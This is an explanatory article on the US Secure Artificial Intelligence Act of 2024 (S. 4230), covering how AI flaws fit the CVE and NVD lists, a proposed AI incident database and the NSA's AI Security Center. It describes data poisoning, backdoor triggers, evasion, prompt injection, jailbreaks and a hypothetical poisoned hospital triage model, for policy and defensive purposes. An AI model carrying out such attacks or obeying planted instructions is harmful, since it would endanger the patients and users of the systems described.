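# The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 4230)

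## What the bill proposed and the system it set out to change

The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 4230) was a United States Senate bill about how the federal government keeps track of security flaws and harmful incidents in artificial intelligence. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on 1 May 2024. They co-chaired the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus, and Warner also chaired the Select Committee on Intelligence at the time. The bill's official purpose, given in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), was to improve how the government recorded and handled the security and safety incidents and risks that AI brings.

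The bill had three main parts. The first covered two existing public lists of software flaws: the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors. It would have required the two agencies to update these lists to include flaws in AI systems, and to find another procedure for flaws that did not fit. The second part called for a new public database of AI incidents, which companies, researchers and others would report voluntarily. The third would have set up an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency. S. 4230 never left the Senate Commerce Committee, but Congress enacted a reduced version of the Center in December 2024. In July 2026, Warner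 used the same text as the basis for a stricter bill.

### From a bug to a patch

The part of the bill about the two lists depends on a routine that security staff follow for ordinary software. CVE-2025-54795, the number for a flaw in Anthropic's AI programming assistant, Claude Code, can illustrate it. Although Claude Code is an AI tool, the security firm Expel lists the flaw as a command injection, a very old kind of bug that lets an attacker insert commands for the program to run.

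A well-meaning person who finds a software security flaw reports it to the vendor. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known flaw a single number, so that the vendor's notice, a company's scanning software and a news story all refer to the same flaw. According to NIST, the program dates from 1999 and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, maintains it. MITRE assigns some of the numbers, and authorized organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign others. Many of these authorities are vendors that number the flaws in their own products.

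The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to number a flaw to the authority whose remit fits best, often the vendor. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, directs another authority to number it. An authority that has disclosed a number must publish the full record within 72 hours. The record must identify at least one affected product, using details such as names, versions and dates, and include the flaw's type or cause, a prose description and a public reference.

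The NVD then copies in each new CVE record within about an hour, and NIST's analysts add information such as a severity score and the affected product versions, a step NIST calls enrichment (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). This information lets an organization with thousands of programs work out which entries concern it and which to deal with first. The routine ends with a patch, a corrected version that users install, which for CVE-2025-54795 is Claude Code 1.0.20. The order can vary because, under the rules, authorities assign numbers whether or not a fix exists.

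### The sponsors' case that AI flaws differ

Warner and Tillis argued that this routine did not reflect how attacks on AI work. The press release from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), said that exploits against AI systems "often do not resemble conventional information security exploits." In their summary of the bill, *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Warner and Tillis (2024) granted that AI systems are like ordinary business software in many respects, then listed differences taken from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. AI systems are more opaque, their behavior is harder to reproduce, methods for testing them are less mature, and their failures are harder to predict. Reproducibility probably matters most for a list of flaws, because a record is useful only if a second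 person can confirm that the flaw exists and, later, that it is gone.

The bill names four techniques as examples of how an outsider might exploit an AI system, but defines none of them. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the data used to train a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of an image classifier that works normally until a picture contains a hidden trigger, and then mislabels it. An *evasion* attack changes the input to a trained model. Alterations too slight for a person to notice can make a vision model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A *privacy-based* attack extracts information about the training data, for instance by inferring from a medical model's answers whether a particular patient's record was included.

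*Abuse*, the least self-explanatory of the four terms, means planting hostile or false content in a source that the system reads while it works. For example, a chatbot summarizing a web page may carry out instructions planted there, an attack better known as prompt injection. The attack is hard to stop, according to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, the entry for this weakness in a standard catalog of weakness types, because language models treat every instruction as legitimate and so often cannot distinguish the operator's instructions from an attacker's.

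### Products, versions and patches

A CVE record for the stop-sign attack would be hard to write. The affected product might be the car, the vision model inside it, or every model trained on similar pictures. Listing the affected versions would not mean much either, since the next version will very likely misread other altered signs. The developer has no faulty line of code to correct. It can retrain the model, but that costs far more than a patch and may only replace old errors with new ones. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, as many chatbots do, the customer has nothing to install.

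NVIDIA concludes that models should almost never get CVE numbers. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that both answers are no in nearly all cases, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, fool it or extract its training data, and a record would only restate that. It compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through a web form. The database works as intended, and the fault lies in the application that passed the commands along. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify and replace the corrupted file.

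NVIDIA has a stake in this because it publishes models and would prefer that they not receive CVE numbers. But the CVE Program's own specialists have reached a similar conclusion. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October record that its AI working group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI products, and that the group thought most issues arose in applications rather than in the models. Agreement was hard to reach, and in January of that year the CVE Program (2025) had described the results of a survey on when AI flaws should receive numbers as "surprisingly mixed."

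The argument does not settle where the remaining flaws should be recorded. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic models would want to know if one leaks patient records more readily than the other, even if every model leaks a little. S. 4230 did at least allow for this problem by calling for the agencies to create separate procedures where the existing lists proved unsuitable.

AI flaws now receive CVE identifiers under the same test as other flaws. Under the CVE Program's rules in force since 25 August 2026, a numbering authority may not assign or refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology, and the rules explicitly mention artificial intelligence and machine learning. The authority must determine whether a weakness in a product lets someone damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Prompt injection can pass that test. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident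 response center, displays the record of one such flaw in GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and review code. An outside researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty program, and the record lists the affected versions, among them 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. The record resembles any other entry because the flawed product is GitLab, and the company can release a new version.

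The rules give less guidance on flaws inside a trained model. A product that someone has altered to make it malicious, for example with a backdoor, *may* count as vulnerable, and a poisoned model would seem to qualify. Getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. That could exclude many jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, although the provision does not mention them. An authority that still cannot decide should lean toward assigning a number. Two authorities could both follow these rules and still treat the same model differently.

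### How much the lists could carry

The NVD was already behind on its work when Warner and Tillis proposed to add to it. According to NIST (2026), the database had built up a large backlog of unenriched records since early 2024 and has never cleared it. Warminsky raised this problem in *It's time to rethink the national vulnerabilities database for the AI era* when the bill appeared. The bill authorized no money, but a spokesperson for Warner responded that the senator supported full funding for NIST and noted that the agency had announced an industry consortium to help modernize the database.

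The federal contract that pays for the CVE program almost lapsed in April 2025, but CISA found the money at the last minute. By then, members of the program's board had announced a new non-profit that could take over the work, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025) reported that the extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026. In September 2025, CISA responded to talk of other stewards by insisting that the program belonged with it and that private owners would face conflicts of interest. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported that some in Congress planned in June 2026 to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill.

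Submissions to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. That was still about 6,000 fewer than the 48,171 new CVEs that the vulnerability analyst Jerry Gamblin counted for the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in the NVD. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that month, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The NVD still lists every CVE, but analysts now give priority to certain groups, including flaws in software the federal government uses, and label the rest "lowest priority." NIST moved the whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 into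 a "Not Scheduled" category and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

Forecasters have also had trouble keeping up. In February 2026 an international association of security response teams predicted 50,000 new CVEs for the year. Gamblin's forecast in April was 70,135. The year's total had passed 67,000 by mid-September, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December and attributes the surge to researchers who use AI to search for flaws. Most of the flaws they find are in ordinary software, so the new load on the two lists comes mainly from the use of AI to find bugs, not from the bugs in AI that S. 4230 addressed.

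More than 700 people registered for a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held on the subject in July. Some participants described a tenfold increase in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms in polished prose. Gamblin objected there to words like "apocalypse," arguing that CVE is a naming system and that only a small fraction of the flaws it names ever call for urgent action. That is a fair point about danger to users, but it is less comforting for the people who run the lists, because somebody has to check each report before anyone knows whether it is urgent. Those checks sometimes fail. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 54 of 55 CVEs from a single source described flaws that an AI had invented, and that they had still reached the NVD.

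Both agencies are now trying to rebuild. CISA published a plan to improve CVE data on 23 September 2026. Tom Alrich, a specialist whom Starks (2026) interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, supported all of it but said it missed the program's worst problem, the large and growing share of new records that contain no machine-readable software identifier. The CVE program has also drawn up a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to some of the flaws they discover, provided that a human validates each one.

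In August, NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernizing the NVD, with answers due by 13 October. Poireault's account of the questions mostly covers automation and the pace of AI-assisted discovery. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST also asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment that AI increasingly drives. Warner and Tillis had wanted NIST to investigate a similar question two years earlier.

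## How AI flaws and incidents would have been recorded

The bill would have assigned duties only to government agencies, so no company would have had to report a flaw or change a product. According to AGORA's *Secure A.I. Act* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, the bill applied mainly to government rather than the private sector. Sections 3 and 4 of the U.S. Senate's printed text contain five main duties, with deadlines that would have run from the day the bill became law.

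| Deadline | Agency | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | NIST | Begin evaluating whether existing standards for reporting vulnerabilities suit AI |
| 90 days | CISA, with the NSA and NIST | Convene a process on supply-chain risks in training and maintaining AI models |
| 180 days | NIST | Begin updating the NVD to include AI flaws, and develop another process for those that do not fit |
| 180 days | CISA | Do the same for the CVE program |
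| 1 year | NIST, with CISA | Set up a public database of AI incidents |

By the 180-day deadline, each agency would have had only to begin updating its own list, "to the greatest extent practicable." But by the same date it would have had to identify what makes some AI flaws unsuitable for the list and develop procedures for them. This timing is odd because the second task is harder, and an agency would normally find out what does not fit by trying the update first.

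The bill did not specify what form the alternative would take. It could have been, for example, a separate register of models that leak training data or a new kind of entry without version numbers. The bill required NIST's version to cover how people manage such flaws, and CISA's version to cover how people identify and number them. These clauses did not require the two agencies to develop compatible systems, although the existing lists are useful largely because the NVD builds on CVE numbers.

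The 30-day evaluation concerned voluntary consensus standards, rules that industry bodies agree on, such as how someone who finds a flaw should approach the vendor. NIST was to consult outside groups and report to eight congressional committees within 180 days of carrying out the evaluation. Since the evaluation had no end date, the report had no fixed due date. If NIST found the existing processes inadequate, it had to start revising them. The bill named one of these, Binding Operational Directive 20-01, a 2020 Department of Homeland Security order that requires civilian federal agencies to publish a policy for outsiders who find flaws in their systems. A researcher could have learned from a revised directive where to report a federal chatbot that leaks data, and whether the agency considers such testing acceptable.

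### The supply chain of a model

CISA would have had 90 days to bring companies and other interested groups together to encourage good practice on five concerns that arise before a model is released. The first was the collection, cleaning and labeling of data, particularly by remote workers and foreign labor. The second was poor documentation of training data and of how developers store test data, along with uncertainty about where training data originated. The third was human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers so that the developer can refine it, and the bill again singled out remote and foreign workers. The last two were large open-source datasets, including risks to the sites that host them, and proprietary datasets that contain sensitive or personal information.

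The bill did not explain its concern about labor, which was presumably that a worker the developer never meets could mislabel data on purpose, either independently or on someone else's instructions. This is a plausible way to poison data, though an employee in the developer's own office could do the same. The practices would have been voluntary, so their effect would have depended on whether developers adopted them or customers made them a condition of purchase.

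### From a report to a public entry

The fifth duty, the incident database, was the only entirely new system in these sections. An incident is an event, unlike a vulnerability, which is a weakness that may go unnoticed for years. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could have reported confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST. The list does not mention individuals, so it is unclear whether a nurse or a patient could have reported an incident on their own.

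The bill would have required NIST to set up reporting channels that kept the identity of any affected party confidential and to use standard formats wherever possible. NIST would also have had to link all reports of the same incident to a single identifier, much as the CVE program does for flaws. This may be hard to do for AI incidents. If one faulty update made a model fail in ten hospitals, NIST could reasonably have counted one incident or ten, and the bill gave no rule for choosing.

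The database would have had to distinguish security incidents from safety incidents. A *security incident* is an event that increases the risk that an AI system will operate in a way that lets a third party extract information about its behavior or characteristics, or that increases a third party's ability to manipulate the system to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. A *safety incident* is an event that increases the risk that the system's operation will cause physical or psychological harm, or will endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The main difference is that a safety incident need not involve a third party, as when a model makes a dangerous mistake. One event can meet both definitions, and NIST would have had to decide how to record it.

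Not every report would have appeared. NIST's director had to decide whether an incident presented a "material" risk, a word the bill left undefined. The director was to give priority to incidents that met any one of three conditions:

- the AI system is used in critical infrastructure or is safety-critical;
- the incident would have a high-severity or catastrophic impact on the people or economy of the United States;
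- the AI system is in wide commercial or public-sector use.

The last of the three conditions is much looser than the others, because even a trivial fault in a popular chatbot would meet it. A little-known hiring tool might have a serious fault that meets none of them.

Published entries would have had to keep those affected anonymous unless they consented to being named. NIST would also have had to draw on public reports, which would include news stories, so the database would not have depended entirely on voluntary submissions.

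### A poisoned triage model

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions fit together. A hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients by urgency based on nurses' intake notes. The developer trained it partly on a public collection of old patient records, to which an attacker had added several hundred false ones. Each false record describes chest pain, contains the phrase "referred by telehealth" and is labeled "low urgency." The trained model ranks most patients well, but it ranks patients last if their notes describe chest pain and contain that phrase.

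The hidden trigger is an AI security vulnerability as soon as training ends. The definition requires only a weakness that a third party *could* exploit without authorization, and it lists data poisoning as an example. The CVE program could assign this flaw a number and the NVD would then list it, which fits the exception that NVIDIA allows for deliberately poisoned models. The fallback would matter if a dozen hospitals had each trained the model further on their own patients' data. The trigger might remain in only some of their copies, and no one could tell which from a list of version numbers.

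The poisoning is also a security incident, even if nobody ever uses the trigger, because it increased an outsider's ability to manipulate the model. The developer, the hospital or a university team that noticed the false records could report it, and NIST would put all their reports under one identifier.

It also becomes a safety incident once it makes harm to patients more likely, arguably from the day the hospital switches the model on. Suppose a nurse sees a man with chest pain at the bottom of the list and moves him to the top. The man is fine, but the wrong ranking still increased the risk to him, so the hospital could report it. NIST would very likely find the risk material, and a hospital system would meet the first priority condition. The public entry would omit the names of the hospital and the patient unless they agreed otherwise. CISA might use the supply-chain process to encourage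 developers to check the origin of public medical records. The bill would not give either agency the power to make the hospital turn the model off or the developer retrain it.

Even without an attacker, the model could rank older women with heart attacks too low because the original records included few of them. This flaw could hurt more people than the poisoning, but it would be neither a vulnerability nor a security incident under the bill because no third party is exploiting anything. The CVE program and the NVD would not have recorded it, and neither would the fallback, which covered only security vulnerabilities. The hospital could have reported each dangerous ranking as a safety incident, so the new database is the only part of the bill that would have recorded the problem.

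### Problems in the drafting

Soon after the bill appeared, the law firm Benesch pointed out in *New AI Security Bill Introduced to Improve Tracking and Processing* (2024) that neither incident definition requires actual harm or unauthorized activity, only an increase in risk. The definitions therefore cover near misses, which Warner and Tillis wanted to include, but they also cover very minor events because they set no minimum for the increase.

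The first half of the security definition is especially broad. Unlike the definition of a vulnerability, it does not require the third party to act without authorization, and it does not mention any hostile purpose. Read literally, it could cover a developer's decision to open a model to the public, since users can then learn a good deal about how the model behaves. The test of material risk would presumably have screened out such cases, but only after someone at NIST had read the reports. This breadth matters little to companies in a voluntary scheme, because they can ignore it. It would be a much more serious defect in a law that punished them for failing to report.

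The bill also did not define "artificial intelligence," although the drafters could have used the definition Congress enacted in 2020. The term would surely cover a hospital triage model that learned from patient records. It is unclear whether it would also cover a triage score that doctors wrote by hand, assigning points for age and blood pressure.

The bill gave people who reported flaws or incidents no protection from lawsuits, and it did not explicitly exempt their reports from public-records law. The Freedom of Information Act already lets agencies withhold confidential business information, which might have covered much of what a company sent in. Still, a cautious lawyer would want more certainty before a company told the government about a model that had endangered patients. Congress had addressed a similar worry in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects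 companies that share certain information about cyber threats. Those protections might have applied to some reports of attacks on AI, but probably not to a report about a model that made a mistake without being attacked.

The bill would have kept those "affected" anonymous, but it did not define the term. Patients plainly count, and the hospital probably does. If the developer counts too, the public entry might omit the model's name, which is the fact another hospital would most need.

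Some of the wording looks like simple error. If NIST's director concluded that existing reporting processes were inadequate, "the Director" was to begin updating them in consultation with the director of NIST. One of these two references was probably meant to be to CISA's director, since the directive to be updated falls within CISA's area. A later clause would have required "the Director" to avoid duplicating another law's reporting requirements, but the section gives duties to the directors of both agencies, so it is unclear which one is meant.

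The lack of money was a bigger problem, because the database would have created permanent work for NIST, which was already behind on the National Vulnerability Database. Staff would have had to assess each report, match it with others, anonymize it and classify it. NIST could have met the one-year deadline by launching a website without enough staff to maintain it.

### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

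Warner and Tillis argued that shared records of incidents and near misses would help organizations spot trends and prevent later failures. They said incident reporting had helped create and deepen a culture of safety in industries such as aviation. When companies share information voluntarily, security experts can also give them guidance suited to their systems. A developer's engineers know about faults that no official would think to ask about, and they will probably say more if they are not afraid of punishment.

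The aviation comparison supports voluntary reporting, but on different terms from the bill's. American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NIST is similar, because it writes standards and does not punish companies. But the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty when a pilot promptly reports an inadvertent violation to NASA, and S. 4230 had nothing like this waiver. Aviation reporting is also not entirely voluntary, since aircraft operators must notify federal investigators of accidents.

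Voluntary reporting could leave the records incomplete and misleading, because the organizations with the most to report often have the most to lose by reporting it. A careful hospital that reported every near miss, for example, would look more dangerous than a careless one that reported nothing. A rise in reports could mean that AI was failing more often or that people had become more willing to report failures.

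S. 4230 lacked liability protection, which could have discouraged companies from reporting incidents. Some evidence for this comes from the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a voluntary forum that the Department of Homeland Security created in 2006. It gave participants liability protection so that executives could discuss incidents with less fear of regulators or antitrust claims. The department's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a group through which health organizations exchange information on threats, said that industry leaders had relied on the old protections to talk candidly, and that legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Weiss speaks for organizations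 that would benefit from a legal shield, and his testimony doesn't show how many reports are missing.

The CVE program has received far more reports than its staff can easily check. Researchers have incentives to report software flaws, such as professional credit and sometimes a bounty. A hospital gets neither for reporting that its AI system misranked a heart patient, so the number of CVE reports is a poor guide to how many AI incidents companies would disclose.

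Slow implementation is one problem with compulsory reporting. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 to make infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents. In early 2026, CISA had still not issued the regulation needed to put the law into effect, although Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters he hoped for an announcement within weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. S. 4230 called for an effort to avoid duplicating that law's requirements. The overlap would have been limited anyway, because a law about cyber incidents does not cover a triage model that fails without an attacker.

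On balance, a voluntary database was a reasonable place to start in 2024, when there was no settled way to describe an AI incident and a compulsory one would have had to penalize companies under very vague definitions. Legal protection for those who reported incidents and a budget for NIST would have made it much better.

### What the government built instead

Some sharing of this kind developed without the bill. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for companies that wanted to share information voluntarily about AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. *Executive Order 14306* (2025) then set binding requirements, but only for agencies. It gave the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to add AI vulnerabilities and compromises to their agencies' existing routines, including incident tracking. They also had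 to share indicators of compromise, the technical traces that suggest an attacker has broken into a system. This comes close to Warner and Tillis's idea of fitting AI into existing procedures, but it did not involve a public record, and the AI provision gave NIST no part in the tracking.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, recommended that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate," through existing channels. It also called for revising CISA's incident response playbooks to account for AI and to require security staff to consult their agency's chief AI officer. NIST was to work with industry to include AI in the standards and tools of incident response teams. These measures would help agencies cope with failures, but they would not create a public list from which others could learn. The Center for a New American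 Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, called the plan an ambitious foundation but "a high-level blueprint" that left open questions about implementation and legal authority.

The plan's closest equivalent to the bill's reporting channel was an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Such centers let companies in one sector, such as health or banking, warn each other about threats. The AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. In early 2026, Andersen said a draft memo on it was still circulating among agencies and there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He also said the government wanted to get the center right so that industry would not feel it needed a parallel group.

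Industry was already divided over whether to create a new group for sharing this information. The title of IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* indicates that the information technology sector's own center had argued against starting from scratch. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The exchange sounds very much like the parallel group Andersen had hoped to avoid.

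By then the administration had turned to a different problem, vulnerabilities in software. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities, using the government's existing authorities and resources.

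Gold Eagle mostly concerns flaws that AI finds, whereas S. 4230 concerned flaws in AI itself. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described Gold Eagle's purpose as letting AI developers and providers of essential services share the vulnerabilities they discover without duplicating each other's work. Gold Eagle might cover a poisoned triage model if somebody treated it as vulnerable software, but it would not cover a model that underrates heart attacks in older women.

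The order gave CISA a consulting role in the clearinghouse, but the agency's wider position in AI security looks uncertain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the administration has left CISA out of public discussions of the new group. Experts told Geller that, without CISA, the task force could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported that the task force met on 12 November to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information was then close to expiring.

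## The AI Security Center at the National Security Agency

Section 5 of S. 4230 would have required the NSA's director to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center within 90 days, although the agency already had one. General Paul Nakasone, the outgoing director, had announced it on 28 September 2023, seven months before the bill, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The bill would have given the existing Center a legal basis, making it harder for a later director to close. It would also have added duties, the most ambitious of which was to open the Center to outside researchers.

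The NSA's own plans for the Center were narrower. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, quotes a report in *NSA AI Security Center* that traces the Center to an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Nakasone wanted a "focal point" for applying foreign intelligence to the problem. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the Center brought together the agency's existing AI security work, and Nakasone said it would work with American companies, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners. It would mainly serve military suppliers and the operators of national security systems, which include the government's classified computer networks.

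### What the bill asked for

The bill gave the Center four specific duties and let the director add others. Two of the four matched the NSA's existing plans: promoting the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry, and writing guidance on preventing or limiting *counter-AI*. The bill defined counter-AI as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. This definition covers a thief who sends a bank's fraud detector thousands of slightly different payments to learn which ones it lets through, but not an auditor who does the same thing to improve the detector.

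The third duty was to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, which NIST had recently set up to test advanced models. The bill did not specify what the two would do together.

The fourth was to run a research *test-bed*, a secure computing environment where academic and private researchers could study the security of AI systems, including proprietary models. Suppose a university team wants to test whether it can extract training data from a company's model. From outside, the team can only send the model questions, and the company may cut the team off if the questions look suspicious. If the company consented, the NSA could host the model on secure machines and let the team study it there, perhaps with access to its internal workings. The researchers would pay a subsidized price, while other federal agencies would cover the full cost of their own use.

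A separate clause required the director to find ways to give qualified independent researchers access to proprietary models, possibly through "contractual incentives." The government could, for example, offer better terms to a vendor that lent its model. Vendors could still refuse, and those with the weakest security would have the most reason to do so.

The bill also allowed the NSA to restrict publication of researchers' findings "only to the extent necessary" to protect classified information, or proprietary information about models that vendors had lent. Embarrassment to the agency or a vendor would not have been a sufficient reason. The rule is strict as written, but the government decides what is classified, and the bill set no deadline for reviewing a paper and no procedure for appealing a decision. Vendors could also have tried to use the exception for proprietary information to block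 findings. If the university team found a prompt that made the model output patients' records, the vendor might have argued that the weakness was itself proprietary.

As with the incident database, the bill provided no money for any of this. The director was to rely as far as practicable on resources provided under section 5.2 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the test-bed might soon have needed another source of computing resources.

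### Three versions of the text

In June 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee, which Warner chaired, included a nearly identical provision in its annual authorization bill (U.S. Congress, *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505*, 2024). In December, Congress enacted a much shorter version as section 6504 of Public Law 118-159, the annual defense law (U.S. Congress, *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*).

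| Provision | S. 4230, section 5 (May 2024) | Senate authorization bill, section 505 (June 2024) | Public Law 118-159, section 6504 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the Center within 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance against counter-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure adoption in national security systems and the defense industry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other functions the director chooses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
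| Subsidized research test-bed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent researchers' access to proprietary models, with vendors' consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordination with the AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on closing the Center | None | None | Not for three years, and only after a report to Congress |

The new rule bars the NSA from closing the Center before 23 December 2027, three years after the president signed the law. At least six months before any closure, the director must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons and covering the Center's effectiveness, priority and use of resources. To close it on the first possible day, the director would have to report by 23 June 2027. The committees would not have to agree to the closure. The rule also does not protect the Center's staff or budget, so a director who lost interest could let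 it shrink.

Congress removed the requirement that the Center run a test-bed, but the Center can probably still run one. The director may assign it any other function the director considers appropriate, which could include hosting researchers and borrowing models from willing vendors. Without the requirement, however, there is no subsidy to claim and no rule limiting censorship.

The official documents do not make clear why Congress made the cuts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), its report on the June bill, predates them by six months. The report's one-sentence description of section 505 mentions only one function of the Center, the test-bed, so the committee evidently did not consider the test-bed minor. The enacted law, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), gives no reason either. Section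 6003 leaves explanation to a statement by the chairs of the two intelligence committees in the Congressional Record.

Cost and overlap with NIST are plausible reasons. Subsidized computing is expensive, and in August 2024 NIST announced agreements that gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. But those agreements covered the government's own testing and did not replace a facility for independent researchers. Still, Warner praised the law for providing resources to develop the Center, according to MLex's *Senator Warner lauds US funding to fight cyber, AI threats* (2024). The National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) noted that the final compromise left out many other AI bills altogether.

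### Guidance and new duties

Most of the Center's publicly visible work is advice. The Center published its first unclassified guidance, on deploying AI systems securely, in 2024, Federal News Network reported. According to the NSA, the Center released joint guidance in May 2025 on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. That subject includes data poisoning, which concerned Warner and Tillis. The NSA has also put its name to guidance that other agencies helped write. A December 2025 document covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Another, which the NSA (2026) announced in April, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The announcements credit the agency as a whole, so the Center's share of the work is unclear.

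Congress amended section 6504 in December 2025. Section 6601 of Public Law 119-60, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, requires the Center to develop guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states, the worry that had led the NSA to create it. The NSA must identify:

- weaknesses in advanced AI, especially security problems unique to protecting it from theft or sabotage;
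- the parts of the supply chain that would help a rival state make progress, or let it compromise a system;
- ways to detect, resist and recover from such attacks.

The law sets no deadline, and it lets the NSA share the guidance at a classified level. It also allows the agency to work with volunteer companies and researchers and give them computing resources. This is the closest the amended section comes to the omitted test-bed, but it is optional and is meant to help the NSA write its guidance. Researchers pursuing their own questions are not entitled to these resources. The amendment did not change the rule on closure.

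The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, would restore the test-bed and give the Center a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI developers. For instance, the Center could warn a developer that a foreign group was tampering with its training data or copying its model's abilities without permission. Only developers that serve the military or the intelligence agencies could take part. Anything they told the government under the program would be exempt from public-records law, a protection that S. 4230 did not explicitly give to companies reporting incidents.

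A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA, "through the AI Security Center," to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this help could include joint testing and technical support.

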